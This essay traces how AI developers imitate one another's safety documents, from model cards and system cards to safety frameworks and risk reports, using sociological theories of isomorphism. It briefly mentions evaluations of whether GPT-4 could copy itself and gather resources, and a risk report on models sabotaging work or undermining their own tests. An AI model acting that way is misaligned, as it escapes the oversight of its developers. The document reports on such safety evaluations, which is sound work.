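# How AI developers copy one another's safety documents

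## Safety documents and what makes them a genre

A safety document is a published text in which an AI developer describes the risks of its models and what it does about them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all publish them. Some come out with a new model and report its results on safety tests. Others are standing policies that set out, before a model exists, which dangerous abilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them.

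Researchers and companies, not regulators, invented these formats between 2018 and 2025. They borrowed from one another, often crediting the earlier work in a footnote or a line of thanks. The borrowing matters because an outsider who wants to know whether a model is dangerous depends heavily on what its developer chose to write down. A company that adopts another's format may copy its gaps as well as its good tests.

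### Four forms and their dates

The oldest form of safety document is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed releasing machine-learning models with a record of one or two pages. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. They posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019, so it is cited under either year.

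Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards out of concern about fairness. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with such systems gave buyers little warning. Model cards therefore centered on test results broken down by age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of these. Each card had nine headings: Model Details, Intended Use, Factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), Metrics, Evaluation Data, Training Data, Quantitative Analyses, Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

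The proposal also let a developer leave out a good deal and still follow the format. Under Training Data, Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a developer might be unable to provide the information, and asked for a minimum in that case. They wrote that the section on model details should not require a company to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they invited people to tailor the headings to the case.

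The system card began as Meta's response to what it saw as a gap in the model card. In a blog post of 23 February 2022, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, the company called model cards a "broadly accepted standard" but argued that they miss what happens when models work in combination. The same image classifier may help to flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, and a card about the classifier alone describes neither use. Meta's pilot card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, gave the technical specification. A reader starts from a diagram of the system's components, clicks through to a model card for each model, and can then follow an example input through the whole system, changing it to see how the result changes. By June 2023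 Meta had shared 22 system cards for the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2023).

OpenAI used the name "system card" for something different. In April 2022 it published a document about its image generator DALL·E 2, titled "DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations". According to its opening lines, which are reproduced in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports on AI harms, the document summarizes initial findings on risks and measures against them. The file name contains the words "system card", but the title does not. OpenAI put the words in the title in March 2023, with the *GPT-4 System Card*, whose main text runs to nearly thirty pages. The *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve areas of risk, from hallucinations (confident falsehoods) to weapons and economic effects, and compares an early version of the model with the version that OpenAI launched.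 More than 50 outside experts had tested the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not yet.

In the card's first footnote, OpenAI credited "the concepts of model cards and system cards" and cited the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's blog post, and its own DALL·E 2 document. So OpenAI had come to treat the DALL·E 2 document as an early example of the type. By October it was linking to that document simply as a system card.

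Unlike both kinds of card, which describe an existing model, a safety framework deals mostly with models that do not exist yet. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document of this kind. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 1 covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic put the language models of the time at level 2, where a model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but gives an attacker no reliable help beyond what a search engine would. Level 3 has much stricter security and testing requirements. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to write the level 4 safety measures before any model reached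 level 3.

Anthropic (2023) gave examples in its policy of the scale of harm it had in mind, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a history of the policy by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the testing team of the same nonprofit that had examined GPT-4, for originating the broader framework that inspired its own. The team later became independent and is now called METR. A framework stays in force until the company revises it, and Anthropic revises its own often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July of that year. Other developers soon had frameworks too. In the second *International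 AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025.

The newest form is the stand-alone risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published on 28 October 2025, assessed the risk that the company's own models would act of their own accord in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was a rehearsal, because Claude Opus 4, the model it covered, had not crossed the policy threshold at which Anthropic expected to need this kind of argument (Anthropic, 2025). In February 2026 Anthropic gave risk reports their own section in version 3.0 of the policy, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says they are due every three to six months.

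A risk report is organised differently from a card, which covers one area of risk after another. Much of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 consists of numbered claims. One is about what the company expected of the model before testing it, another is about what the tests of its behaviour found, and a third is about the model's inability to undermine those tests. The reader is supposed to check whether the claims are true and whether together they justify the conclusion.

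### Writers and readers

In nearly all safety documents, the developer's own staff are writing about its product. Two designers and two software engineers signed Meta's first post on system cards. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI thanked its outside testers by name and added that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans. It also acknowledged using GPT-4 to help summarise and copy-edit the card. The pilot risk report has four named authors, and two of their colleagues wrote an internal review of it.

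The intended readers are more varied. Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds, including policymakers, software developers who build on a model, and people affected by its decisions. Meta hoped that non-experts would be able to follow its system cards. METR, by contrast, read the pilot risk report as a professional critic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without the passages it had redacted for the public. METR (2026) also reviewed two successive versions of the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March.

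From the start, safety documents have been written partly for rival developers to read and, in some cases, imitate. One of the seven uses that Mitchell and colleagues gave for a model card was to let model developers compare results with other models and make decisions about training their own. OpenAI ended the GPT-4 card with steps it encouraged other language model developers to adopt. When Anthropic announced its framework, it said it hoped to give "useful inspiration" to other companies facing similar decisions.

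### What a genre is

Tracing imitation requires a way to tell which documents belong together, and genre is a better guide than title. Carolyn Miller, a scholar of rhetoric, argued in *Genre as Social Action* (1984) that a definition of genre should start from what people do with a type of text in a recurring situation, and consider the text's form second. For example, a speech is a eulogy because someone has died and the mourners expect a speech that honours the dead, so a speech with the same structure at a retirement party is not a eulogy.

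JoAnne Yates and Wanda Orlikowski applied the idea to the workplace in *Genres of Organizational Communication* (1992). In their account, members of an organisation share a genre when they respond to a recurring situation with a communication whose purpose and form they all recognise. The form might include a standard layout or a customary tone. Their main example was the office memo. They also distinguished genre from medium, so a memo can still be a memo when it is sent by e-mail.

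A genre has a recurring situation, a shared purpose and a recognisable form. OpenAI's system cards have all three. The situation is the release of a model. The purpose is to tell outsiders what risks the company found and why it thinks it can release the model anyway. In the *Sora 2 System Card*, a later card for a video generator, OpenAI says it will describe the model's capabilities, its potential risks and the measures for deploying it safely. The form includes a description of the model, test results grouped by type of risk, a list of safeguards and usually some thanks to outside testers. The medium has varied without much effect, as Yates and Orlikowski would expect. The DALL·E 2 document was a plain text file in a code repository, and the later cards are typeset PDFs.

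By the same test, a safety framework belongs to another genre, because a company writes it before the releases it governs and uses it to make promises. A risk report responds to a different situation again. Anthropic finalised its pilot report in October 2025, with an evidence cutoff in August, about a model that was already in public use. "Safety document" is an umbrella term for several genres, and comparing one company's framework with another's card would mostly show the differences between genres.

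Google's release document is hard to classify. Google calls it a model card, the name its own researchers coined for a one- or two-page record built around error rates for different groups of people. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) opens by promising essential information on known limitations, "mitigation approaches, and safety performance", which is a fair description of what OpenAI puts in a system card. Both companies' documents accompany the launch of a major model, and their purposes overlap heavily.

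The match in form is less close because Google splits its reporting between two documents. In the same month it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks from the same model. The framework behind that report covers weapons information, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Google DeepMind states on its website that the model cards summarise results given in full in its safety reports. A fair comparison therefore sets both Google documents beside OpenAI's system card, since the companion report may fill gaps in the Gemini model card.

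*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a survey and proposal from the software company Red Hat, ran into the same difficulty. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, puts Google under alternative formats, and calls the Transparency Notes that Microsoft publishes for its Copilot products "functionally system-card equivalents". It classifies Microsoft's documents by what they do, following Miller's principle, but classifies Meta's by their name, which is misleading. Meta's 22 cards explain to users how a feed selects what to show them. They do not report tests for dangerous abilities, and Meta does not issue them when it releases a new model. By Miller's test, Google's "model card" is closer to OpenAI's system card than Meta's "system card" is, even though Meta used the name first.

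Google's pair of documents has the same occasion and purpose as OpenAI's card, which is enough to place them in the same genre. Occasion and purpose are easier to agree on than form, where some judgement remains. Neither Miller nor Yates and Orlikowski say how similar two forms must be to count as one, and a stricter reader could treat a summary with a companion report as a separate genre.

### Five levels of copying

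Two documents can belong to the same genre without one being a copy of the other. Two companies that launch similar products may each write about risks, tests and safeguards without looking at the other's text. Anyone who claims that one company copied the other has to identify what it copied, which could be the name, the section headings, the tests, the reasoning from test results to a conclusion, or the sentences themselves. A company can copy any one of these without the others.

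The name is the simplest feature to copy, and a shared name is weak evidence that two documents are similar in other ways. OpenAI clearly took the term "system card" from Meta, since the GPT-4 footnote cites Meta's post, but it took very little else. The GPT-4 card has no clickable diagram of components and no example input for readers to experiment with, which were the features that Procope and colleagues thought made a system card useful.

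A developer that copies a document's headings also adopts a decision about what deserves a section. OpenAI's card for GPT-4V (2023), the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for an image generator, both have a second section titled "Deployment Preparation" that begins with a part called "Learnings from early access". Because both cards come from one company, the match is an example of copied headings but doesn't show that headings pass from one developer to another. A template can spread headings to far more documents, as with the model card template on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models.

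A developer can also adopt a test from another developer. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI reported results on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions designed to test whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Accuracy rose to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version, and OpenAI charted GPT-4's scores beside those of a model from Anthropic. The chart was possible because the models were given the same test. This does not show that either company learned of the test from the other, because Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans had published the questions for anyone to use. Two developers that use the same test may always have found it in a common source, so dates and citations are needed to establish whether one copied the other.

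Copied reasoning is harder to spot. Developers have to argue from "the model answered these questions" to "the risk is acceptable", and that argument can pass from card to card in new words. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI considered whether an image generator could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It cited the GPT-4 card's point that information is only one of several "ingredients" for such weapons. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licences make hard to get. OpenAI reported that testers had found minimal risk because the images were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and the other ingredients would still be missing. It had adapted the argument to images and credited the earlier card, again one of its own, so any flaw in the argument about ingredients is now in both cards.

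Safety documents also share whole sentences. The GPT-4 card has a footnote that reads "This document takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards", and within the year OpenAI had reused it as boilerplate in the GPT-4V and DALL·E 3 cards. The GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 cards also share, almost word for word, the disclaimer that testers do not endorse the company's plans. Matching sentences are the easiest kind of copying to prove, since two writers seldom choose the same thirteen words by accident, and a computer can search thousands of documents for them. They may also matter least, because a reader learns nothing about either model from a shared acknowledgement. A reworded argument is much harder to trace, and the conclusion about the model's safety may rest on it.

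## Imitation and other reasons documents come to look alike

Copying is one of several reasons two companies' safety documents can resemble each other. A government may have asked both companies for the same information, or one outside group may have tested both models and described its tests in similar words. Since the early 1980s, sociologists have studied the broader question of how organisations in the same field grow alike, a process they call isomorphism.

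### Three kinds of pressure

The standard account of why organisations in the same line of work are so similar is *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. Max Weber, who supplied the image of the iron cage, had attributed the spread of bureaucracy to the market and the modern state. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced the market as the main driver. They also argued that once a group of organisations becomes a recognisable field, with its own regulators, suppliers and experts, the people who run them make them more alike even while trying to change them.

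DiMaggio and Powell named three types of isomorphism. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by organisations that a company depends on, or from the expectations of the wider society. One of their examples is a manufacturer that installs pollution controls because of an environmental law. The pressure can also be informal, so the Frontier AI Safety Commitments may be an example. In connection with a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. No law required them to, but publicly refusing a government can harm a company.

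Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. When managers do not understand a technology well, or cannot say exactly what their goals are, they model their organisation on one that looks successful or legitimate. DiMaggio and Powell pointed to Japan in the late nineteenth century, whose government sent officials to study the courts and police in France and the navy in Britain. The framework that OpenAI published in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, may be an example among safety documents. Like that policy, it graded dangers by level and tied restrictions to the levels. Nobody at the time had an accepted way to show that a model was safe enough, so a company had good reason to look at what a rival had done.

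Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who have the same training, read the same work and move between the same employers share an idea of how to do the job properly. A possible example is the testing team at the Alignment Research Center, now METR, which examined GPT-4 and inspired Anthropic's policy. This small group of specialists helped two rival companies decide what a competent developer should test for. The theory fits only partly, because AI safety testing has no licence or standard degree and is a much looser profession than medicine or accounting.

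Forty years later Powell (2023), in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, condensed the argument into 75 words, mostly about the conditions under which organisations grow alike. If competition is fierce and selects strongly for performance, organisations in the same niche will grow alike for that reason alone. Otherwise, organisations in a well-structured field may still converge if at least one of three conditions holds: they answer to common sources of regulation (coercive), success is ambiguous or unpredictable (mimetic), or a profession is active or certification matters (normative).

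AI developers compete hard over what their models can do, but probably much less over their safety documents, because few customers are likely to choose a model by its system card and outsiders can hardly tell whether a card has prevented any harm. The conditions for mimetic isomorphism can therefore hold for a company's documents even if they do not hold for its products.

DiMaggio and Powell argued that all three pressures can make organisations converge without any evidence that the new practice improves performance. An organisation may still gain by conforming, but often because others reward it for being familiar, which makes it easier to recruit staff, win contracts and pass as reputable. Boxenbaum's review of this literature, *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, connects the idea to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who wrote in 1977 about "rationalized myths", meaning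 shared beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. Such a myth need not be false. It starts as an answer to a widely recognised problem and spreads once people regard it as the proper answer.

By this reasoning, a system card with all the usual sections could reassure customers and officials whether or not its tests are good. A company could even publish one without following the practices it describes, which sociologists call decoupling. A common practice may still work, but the fact that many companies follow it is poor evidence that it does.

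The three types often mix, as DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged, so a company's decision to publish a framework and its choice of what to write may need separate explanations. For example, pressure from governments at Seoul might explain why a company published at all, while the contents came from a rival's framework or from advice by the same few specialists.

### Whom and what firms copy

If organisations imitate others when they are uncertain, they still have to choose which practices to copy. Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of interorganizational imitation*, distinguished three rules for choosing. A firm using frequency imitation copies the most common practice. A firm using trait imitation copies firms of a certain kind, such as large or successful ones. A firm using outcome imitation copies a practice that appears to have worked well for others.

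To see which rules firms follow, Haunschild and Miner studied how companies choose an investment bank, because many companies make this decision and others can observe the results. A company that wants to buy another often pays a bank to advise on the deal, and it has several to choose from. They examined 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993 and measured the outcome by the premium, the amount a buyer pays above the market value of the company it acquires. A low premium generally looks like a good result for the buyer, so if companies learn from outcomes, banks whose earlier clients paid low premiums should win more business.

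*Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997), a Stanford Graduate School of Business press release on Haunschild's research, reports that companies considered a bank's record on price, but only when the results were extremely clear. Companies sometimes chose banks associated with high premiums as well. Haunschild explained that those banks were well known and successful, so their reputation could outweigh their record on price. All three rules of imitation operated independently, and a single choice could reflect more than one.

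When buyers were uncertain what a target was worth or how skilled a bank was, the number of other firms using a bank influenced their choice more. According to the press release, uncertainty also weakened companies' ability to learn from outcomes. Haunschild and Miner are more guarded in their abstract, where they write that uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation but only some forms of trait and outcome imitation.

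Buyers can compare the prices of acquisitions, but AI developers can't compare the results of safety documents in the same way. When a catastrophe is prevented, there is no record of which paragraph or test prevented it. If Haunschild and Miner's findings carry over from banks to documents, developers probably copy mostly what is common and what prominent companies do. They can also see how readers react to a rival's card, such as whether journalists attack it or researchers praise it. A developer that copied on that basis would learn which documents please readers, but not which ones reduce harm.

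Ozmel, Reuer and Wu (2017) later found a similar pattern in acquisitions. In *Interorganizational Imitation and Acquisitions of High-tech Ventures*, they reported that a young technology company was more likely to attract a buyer when recent acquisitions in its subfield had become more numerous or the recent buyers more prominent. Buyers may have been copying a common choice (imitation by frequency) or the choices of prominent companies (imitation by trait). But several buyers could also have separately noticed the same promising technology. Safety documents could likewise be similar because developers copied one another or because they separately reached the same conclusions.

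### Explanations other than imitation

Only one of DiMaggio and Powell's three types, the mimetic, is imitation in the ordinary sense. Coercive and normative pressure can make two companies' documents alike even if neither company has read the other's.

A shared legal duty is the clearest reason, apart from imitation, for documents to look alike. Some governments now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and companies that answer the same list of questions will tend to produce similar headings. The financial sector, which has had detailed regulation for much longer, gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine people at nine British financial firms about how their employers manage AI risks. The firms had converged on having humans check what AI systems produce, on thorough testing, and on dividing responsibility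 between the people closest to the models and a central risk team. The interviewees linked the human checks and the testing to pressure from regulators. If a law is the cause, similar passages should appear around the date it takes effect, use the law's terms, and be rarer in documents from companies it does not cover.

Outside evaluators can also make documents look alike. OpenAI's GPT-4 card and Anthropic's first policy both treat a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help as a danger to test for. The Alignment Research Center had worked with both companies, so neither needed to take the idea from the other. If a resemblance comes from a shared evaluator, it should appear mostly in the passages about that evaluator's tests, and the evaluator's own publications should describe the same method.

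People also take habits with them when they change employer. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and a writer who reuses her old headings at a new company is copying her own work. Practices can also spread through people who stay with one employer. In *Interorganizational imitation* (1993), Haunschild argued that managers who sit on other firms' boards see how those firms make acquisitions and use them as a model. To show that a new hire explains a resemblance, a researcher would look for a change in the company's documents soon after the person arrived. The best evidence would be a match with the former employer's internal material, which a rival could not have read. Outsiders seldom see such material, so this explanation is hard to confirm or rule out.

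Finally, two companies may reach the same answer because they face the same problem. McGee considers institutional theory alongside contingency theory, which holds that the best set of controls depends on an organisation's circumstances. Firms in similar circumstances should therefore end up with similar controls. Four of the firms interviewed had added AI to investment models or back-office processes that they already ran, and all four left their risk procedures unchanged. Four others used AI for new purposes, such as advising clients, and all four changed their procedures. The nature of the task is enough to explain this difference without any copying.

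Any AI developer whose chatbot might explain how to make a poison has a reason to test for it, whether or not other developers do. Safety documents written independently should therefore match on substantial points like this one and differ on arbitrary ones, such as the order of the sections or the number of risk levels. If two documents also match on the arbitrary points, coincidence is a less likely explanation.

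### Evidence of copying

Dates can show that an earlier document didn't copy a later one, but they can't establish that any copying took place. OpenAI used the term "system card" two months after Meta did, but on the dates alone the two companies could have coined it separately. Publication dates can also mislead, because companies share drafts with outsiders, as Anthropic did with METR.

An acknowledgement, such as the GPT-4 card's footnote about Meta's post, shows that the writer knew the earlier work but not how much the writer took from it. A missing acknowledgement shows even less, because companies have no general obligation to cite the sources of their headings and many would rather not publicize that they borrowed from a competitor.

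Shared wording is useful evidence of copying when the wording is odd. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" is a stock phrase in government and defence, so two developers whose cards both contain it may have taken it from other sources. An unusual metaphor, or a list of unrelated items in the same peculiar order, is much less likely to occur twice by chance. Before treating a phrase as a sign of copying, a researcher should check whether it appeared in earlier laws, research papers or evaluators' reports.

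Shared errors are even stronger evidence of copying, because no law or practical problem requires a mistake. Publishers of reference works have long planted errors to detect copying. In *Feist v. Rural*, a copyright case the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, a Kansas telephone company had put invented entries in its directory, and four of them appeared in a competitor's. In safety documents, the equivalent would be a wrong citation or a miscalculated percentage that recurs in another company's card. Both companies could still have taken the error from a third document, so a shared error is more reliable evidence of a common source than of direct copying.

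A last sign of copying is a passage that no longer applies. If the card for a model that produces only text has a section on image quality, the most likely explanation is that someone started from an image generator's card and forgot to delete the section. Such a passage can also help show who copied whom, because the document where it makes sense is probably closer to the original. But the writer may have started from a public template or one of the company's own earlier cards, so a researcher has to check those before naming a rival as the source.

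### An invented example of text overlap

Researchers who compare thousands of documents often use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. It ranges from 0, for sets with nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. With text, the items are often short runs of consecutive words.

In an invented example, Company A writes, "Our testers found no serious risk of misuse before launch," and Company B writes, "Our testers found no serious risk of misuse by amateurs." Each sentence has ten words and therefore eight overlapping runs of three words, starting with "our testers found" and "testers found no". The first eight words are the same in both sentences, so they share six runs, ending with "risk of misuse". Each also has two runs of its own, which makes 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 distinct runs. The Jaccard similarity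 is therefore 6/10, or 0.6.

That score is high for two sentences that make different claims. Company A reports that its testers found no serious risk before launch. Company B's statement covers only amateurs, so a reader has reason to ask about experts.

The score also cannot show whether A copied B or B copied A, because the calculation gives 0.6 whichever sentence comes first. It cannot rule out a third source either. Suppose an evaluator had published a report a year earlier with the sentence "Our testers found no serious risk of misuse." Both companies could have taken the words from that report without seeing each other's documents, and the similarity would still be 0.6. Even a score of 1 would fit all three explanations. To choose between them, a researcher has to go back to dates, acknowledgements and the other evidence. This is easier for researchers who measure similarity among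 models on Hugging Face, because many entries on the site name the earlier model that the listed one was derived from.

Low scores can be just as misleading. If Company B replaced every third word of Company A's sentence with a synonym, each run of three words would contain a changed word and the similarity would drop to 0, even though the claim would be the same. A copied opening can also go unnoticed in long documents. If two documents have 10,000 distinct runs each and share only the six from the example, their similarity is 6/19,994, or about 0.0003. Comparing documents passage by passage avoids this problem, but reworded copies can still score low.

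### The criticism that the theory makes organisations passive

Most summaries of institutional theory describe organisations as conforming to pressures. McGee, who used the theory to interpret the interviews with financial firms, repeats the complaint that it makes organisations look too passive, citing the sociologist W. Richard Scott (2008). McGee concluded that regulation played a significant part in the firms' convergence but could not be the only cause. The firms had adopted the same broad practices but differed in the details of how they carried them out.

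The variation in detail suggests that the firms had some freedom, but the study provides only weak evidence of how they used it. McGee interviewed one person at each of the nine firms, and none of them worked in a risk team. The interviews also provided too little evidence to identify the other causes.

Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, asked individuals more directly about their influence, through questionnaires sent to 12 decision makers in North America and Europe, including a senator, a rabbi and a business executive. Most felt able to bring about change in their organisations, even those in institutions bound by tradition. With so few respondents, all reporting on their own influence, the study shows little more than that some people in such positions do not see themselves as passive.

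DiMaggio and Powell have a partial defence, because their paradox is about people who deliberately try to change their organisations and produce conformity as a result. A manager who studies three rivals' frameworks and adopts the most respected one has made a choice, even if it leaves the field more uniform. Powell nevertheless conceded in his lecture that the original list of mechanisms was incomplete, and suggested adding proselytising, in which an organisation promotes its own practice to others, and convening, in which someone brings the field together and sets its agenda. Both occur among AI developers. When Anthropic announced its policy, it said it hoped to inspire other companies, and the two governments that hosted the Seoul summit put safety frameworks on the agenda.

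Beckert (2010) raised a different objection, that research in this tradition has concentrated on convergence and neglected how organisations become less alike. He argued that the three mechanisms can also produce divergence. For example, two governments might make different demands, or two uncertain companies might choose different organisations to imitate. Google and OpenAI both had the 2018 paper on model cards to build on, yet they now divide their reporting differently.

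## How safety frameworks spread among frontier developers

Safety frameworks are the easiest kind of safety document to trace from company to company, because the first one is known, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, and only about a dozen developers have written one. Most of these are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models of their time.

### The first three

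Anthropic had no rival's framework to copy and took the idea from the specialists at METR, so this first step fits normative isomorphism better than imitation.

The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise, often called an if-then commitment. If a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have particular safeguards in place before going further. The level of capability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold.

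OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. It had announced the work on 26 October, in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit that also reported on voluntary safety commitments the company had made in July, before Anthropic published its framework. OpenAI may have been reacting to Anthropic, to governments, or to both. The statement came five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, which was long enough for OpenAI to react, but outsiders can't tell when the drafting began.

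Google DeepMind was the third developer to publish a framework, releasing its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic later wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, which is true only of OpenAI. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul summit opened, so government pressure is a more plausible explanation for its framework than for OpenAI's.

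### Seoul and the second wave

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month, Amazon on the day the summit opened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three policies in its first edition, in August 2024, and twelve in its March 2025 edition.

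This is good evidence of informal coercive isomorphism. Competition or professional advice could explain why nine companies wrote frameworks, but neither explains why several of them finished within days of a deadline set by governments. All twelve companies had signed the commitments. But the pressure had limits. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories with no framework, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

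The number of developers with safety frameworks hardly changed after the deadline. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) had counted thirteen in their October GovAI policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, because they included Shanghai AI Lab. In 2026 the visible activity was mostly revision. Anthropic reached version 3.4 of its framework in July, Meta issued a second version of its framework under a new name, and OpenAI added a second framework alongside its first.

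The Seoul summit explains the timing of the second wave better than its contents. In the Seoul text, governments asked companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and say what they would do if a model crossed them, which is the if-then structure in general terms. A company that used thresholds in 2025 could have been following that text, a rival's framework, or both. The governments had two published frameworks to draw on when they wrote the Seoul text.

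Companies drafting a framework could also consult guides. METR's survey groups passages from the existing policies under common headings, so a newcomer can see how each company handled each point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a framework should describe, as far as possible, the safeguards a company plans to apply at each threshold. METR lists both guides as resources and offers to talk to developers who are considering a policy. These are channels for normative isomorphism, but there is little direct evidence that any particular company used them. OpenAI thanked "industry peers" for their insights in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) but did not name them.

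METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for an imaginary developer, with sample wording and gaps to fill in. Anyone may reuse it without permission. METR based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to a lesser extent on its own survey. An earlier version was available in English, French and Chinese. A simpler draft, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable.

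METR's August 2025 template came too late to influence the twelve developers' first frameworks, but it could spread their practices to developers that write frameworks later. In its sample threshold for chemical and biological weapons, METR notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each took precautions because a recent model might have crossed a similar threshold. METR then presumes that any model with similar scores on proxy tests has crossed the threshold too. A company that kept this wording would be relying on its rivals' earlier judgements to decide which models are dangerous.

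METR calls its drafts illustrative and does not recommend them. It warns in a bracketed note that the sample safeguards "may not actually be sufficient for their risk tier". Anyone who filled in the template and deleted the bracketed notes would also delete that warning.

The summary of the December 2025 edition of METR's survey says that "all three policies" express an intention to explore outside oversight. The phrase is left over from 2024, and the survey had grown to cover twelve policies by the December 2025 edition.

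### What later drafters kept and changed

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | none |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | none |
| A process for updates | 12 | none |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
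| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing for a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

(Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them has the model.)

Six companies have all nine elements in their frameworks: the first three, plus Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR drew up the list in 2024 from the earliest policies, so the table measures how closely later frameworks resemble those policies and would not show anything later drafters invented. Every company has a process for updating its framework, which takes little effort, but fewer promise to stop developing a model or to test it in a way that brings out its full capabilities.

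The frameworks also came to cover similar risks. Eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons in some form, and at least ten cover cyberattacks. Six cover the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress beyond a company's ability to check it. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are obvious ways to misuse a capable model, so their inclusion is weak evidence of copying. Automated AI research is a more specialised worry, so its appearance in half of the frameworks is stronger evidence of a shared source.

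The closest match in wording is between Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's. Microsoft sorts weapons risk into low, medium, high and critical, the same four labels that OpenAI used in 2023. Microsoft's critical level describes a model that helps an expert "develop a highly dangerous novel threat". OpenAI's describes an expert who can "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", a phrase that dates from its 2023 version. In both frameworks, the medium level covers experts and known threats, and the high level covers novel threats or less skilled people. Such a specific sequence is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so it may have received the text from a business partner's staff rather than imitated a rival.

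Other developers kept the general idea but changed how it works. Magic and xAI rely heavily on numerical scores to decide when a model is dangerous, while Microsoft uses descriptions. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that would cause them. Who makes the decisions also differs. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of how a model might cause severe harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* lets the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a release.

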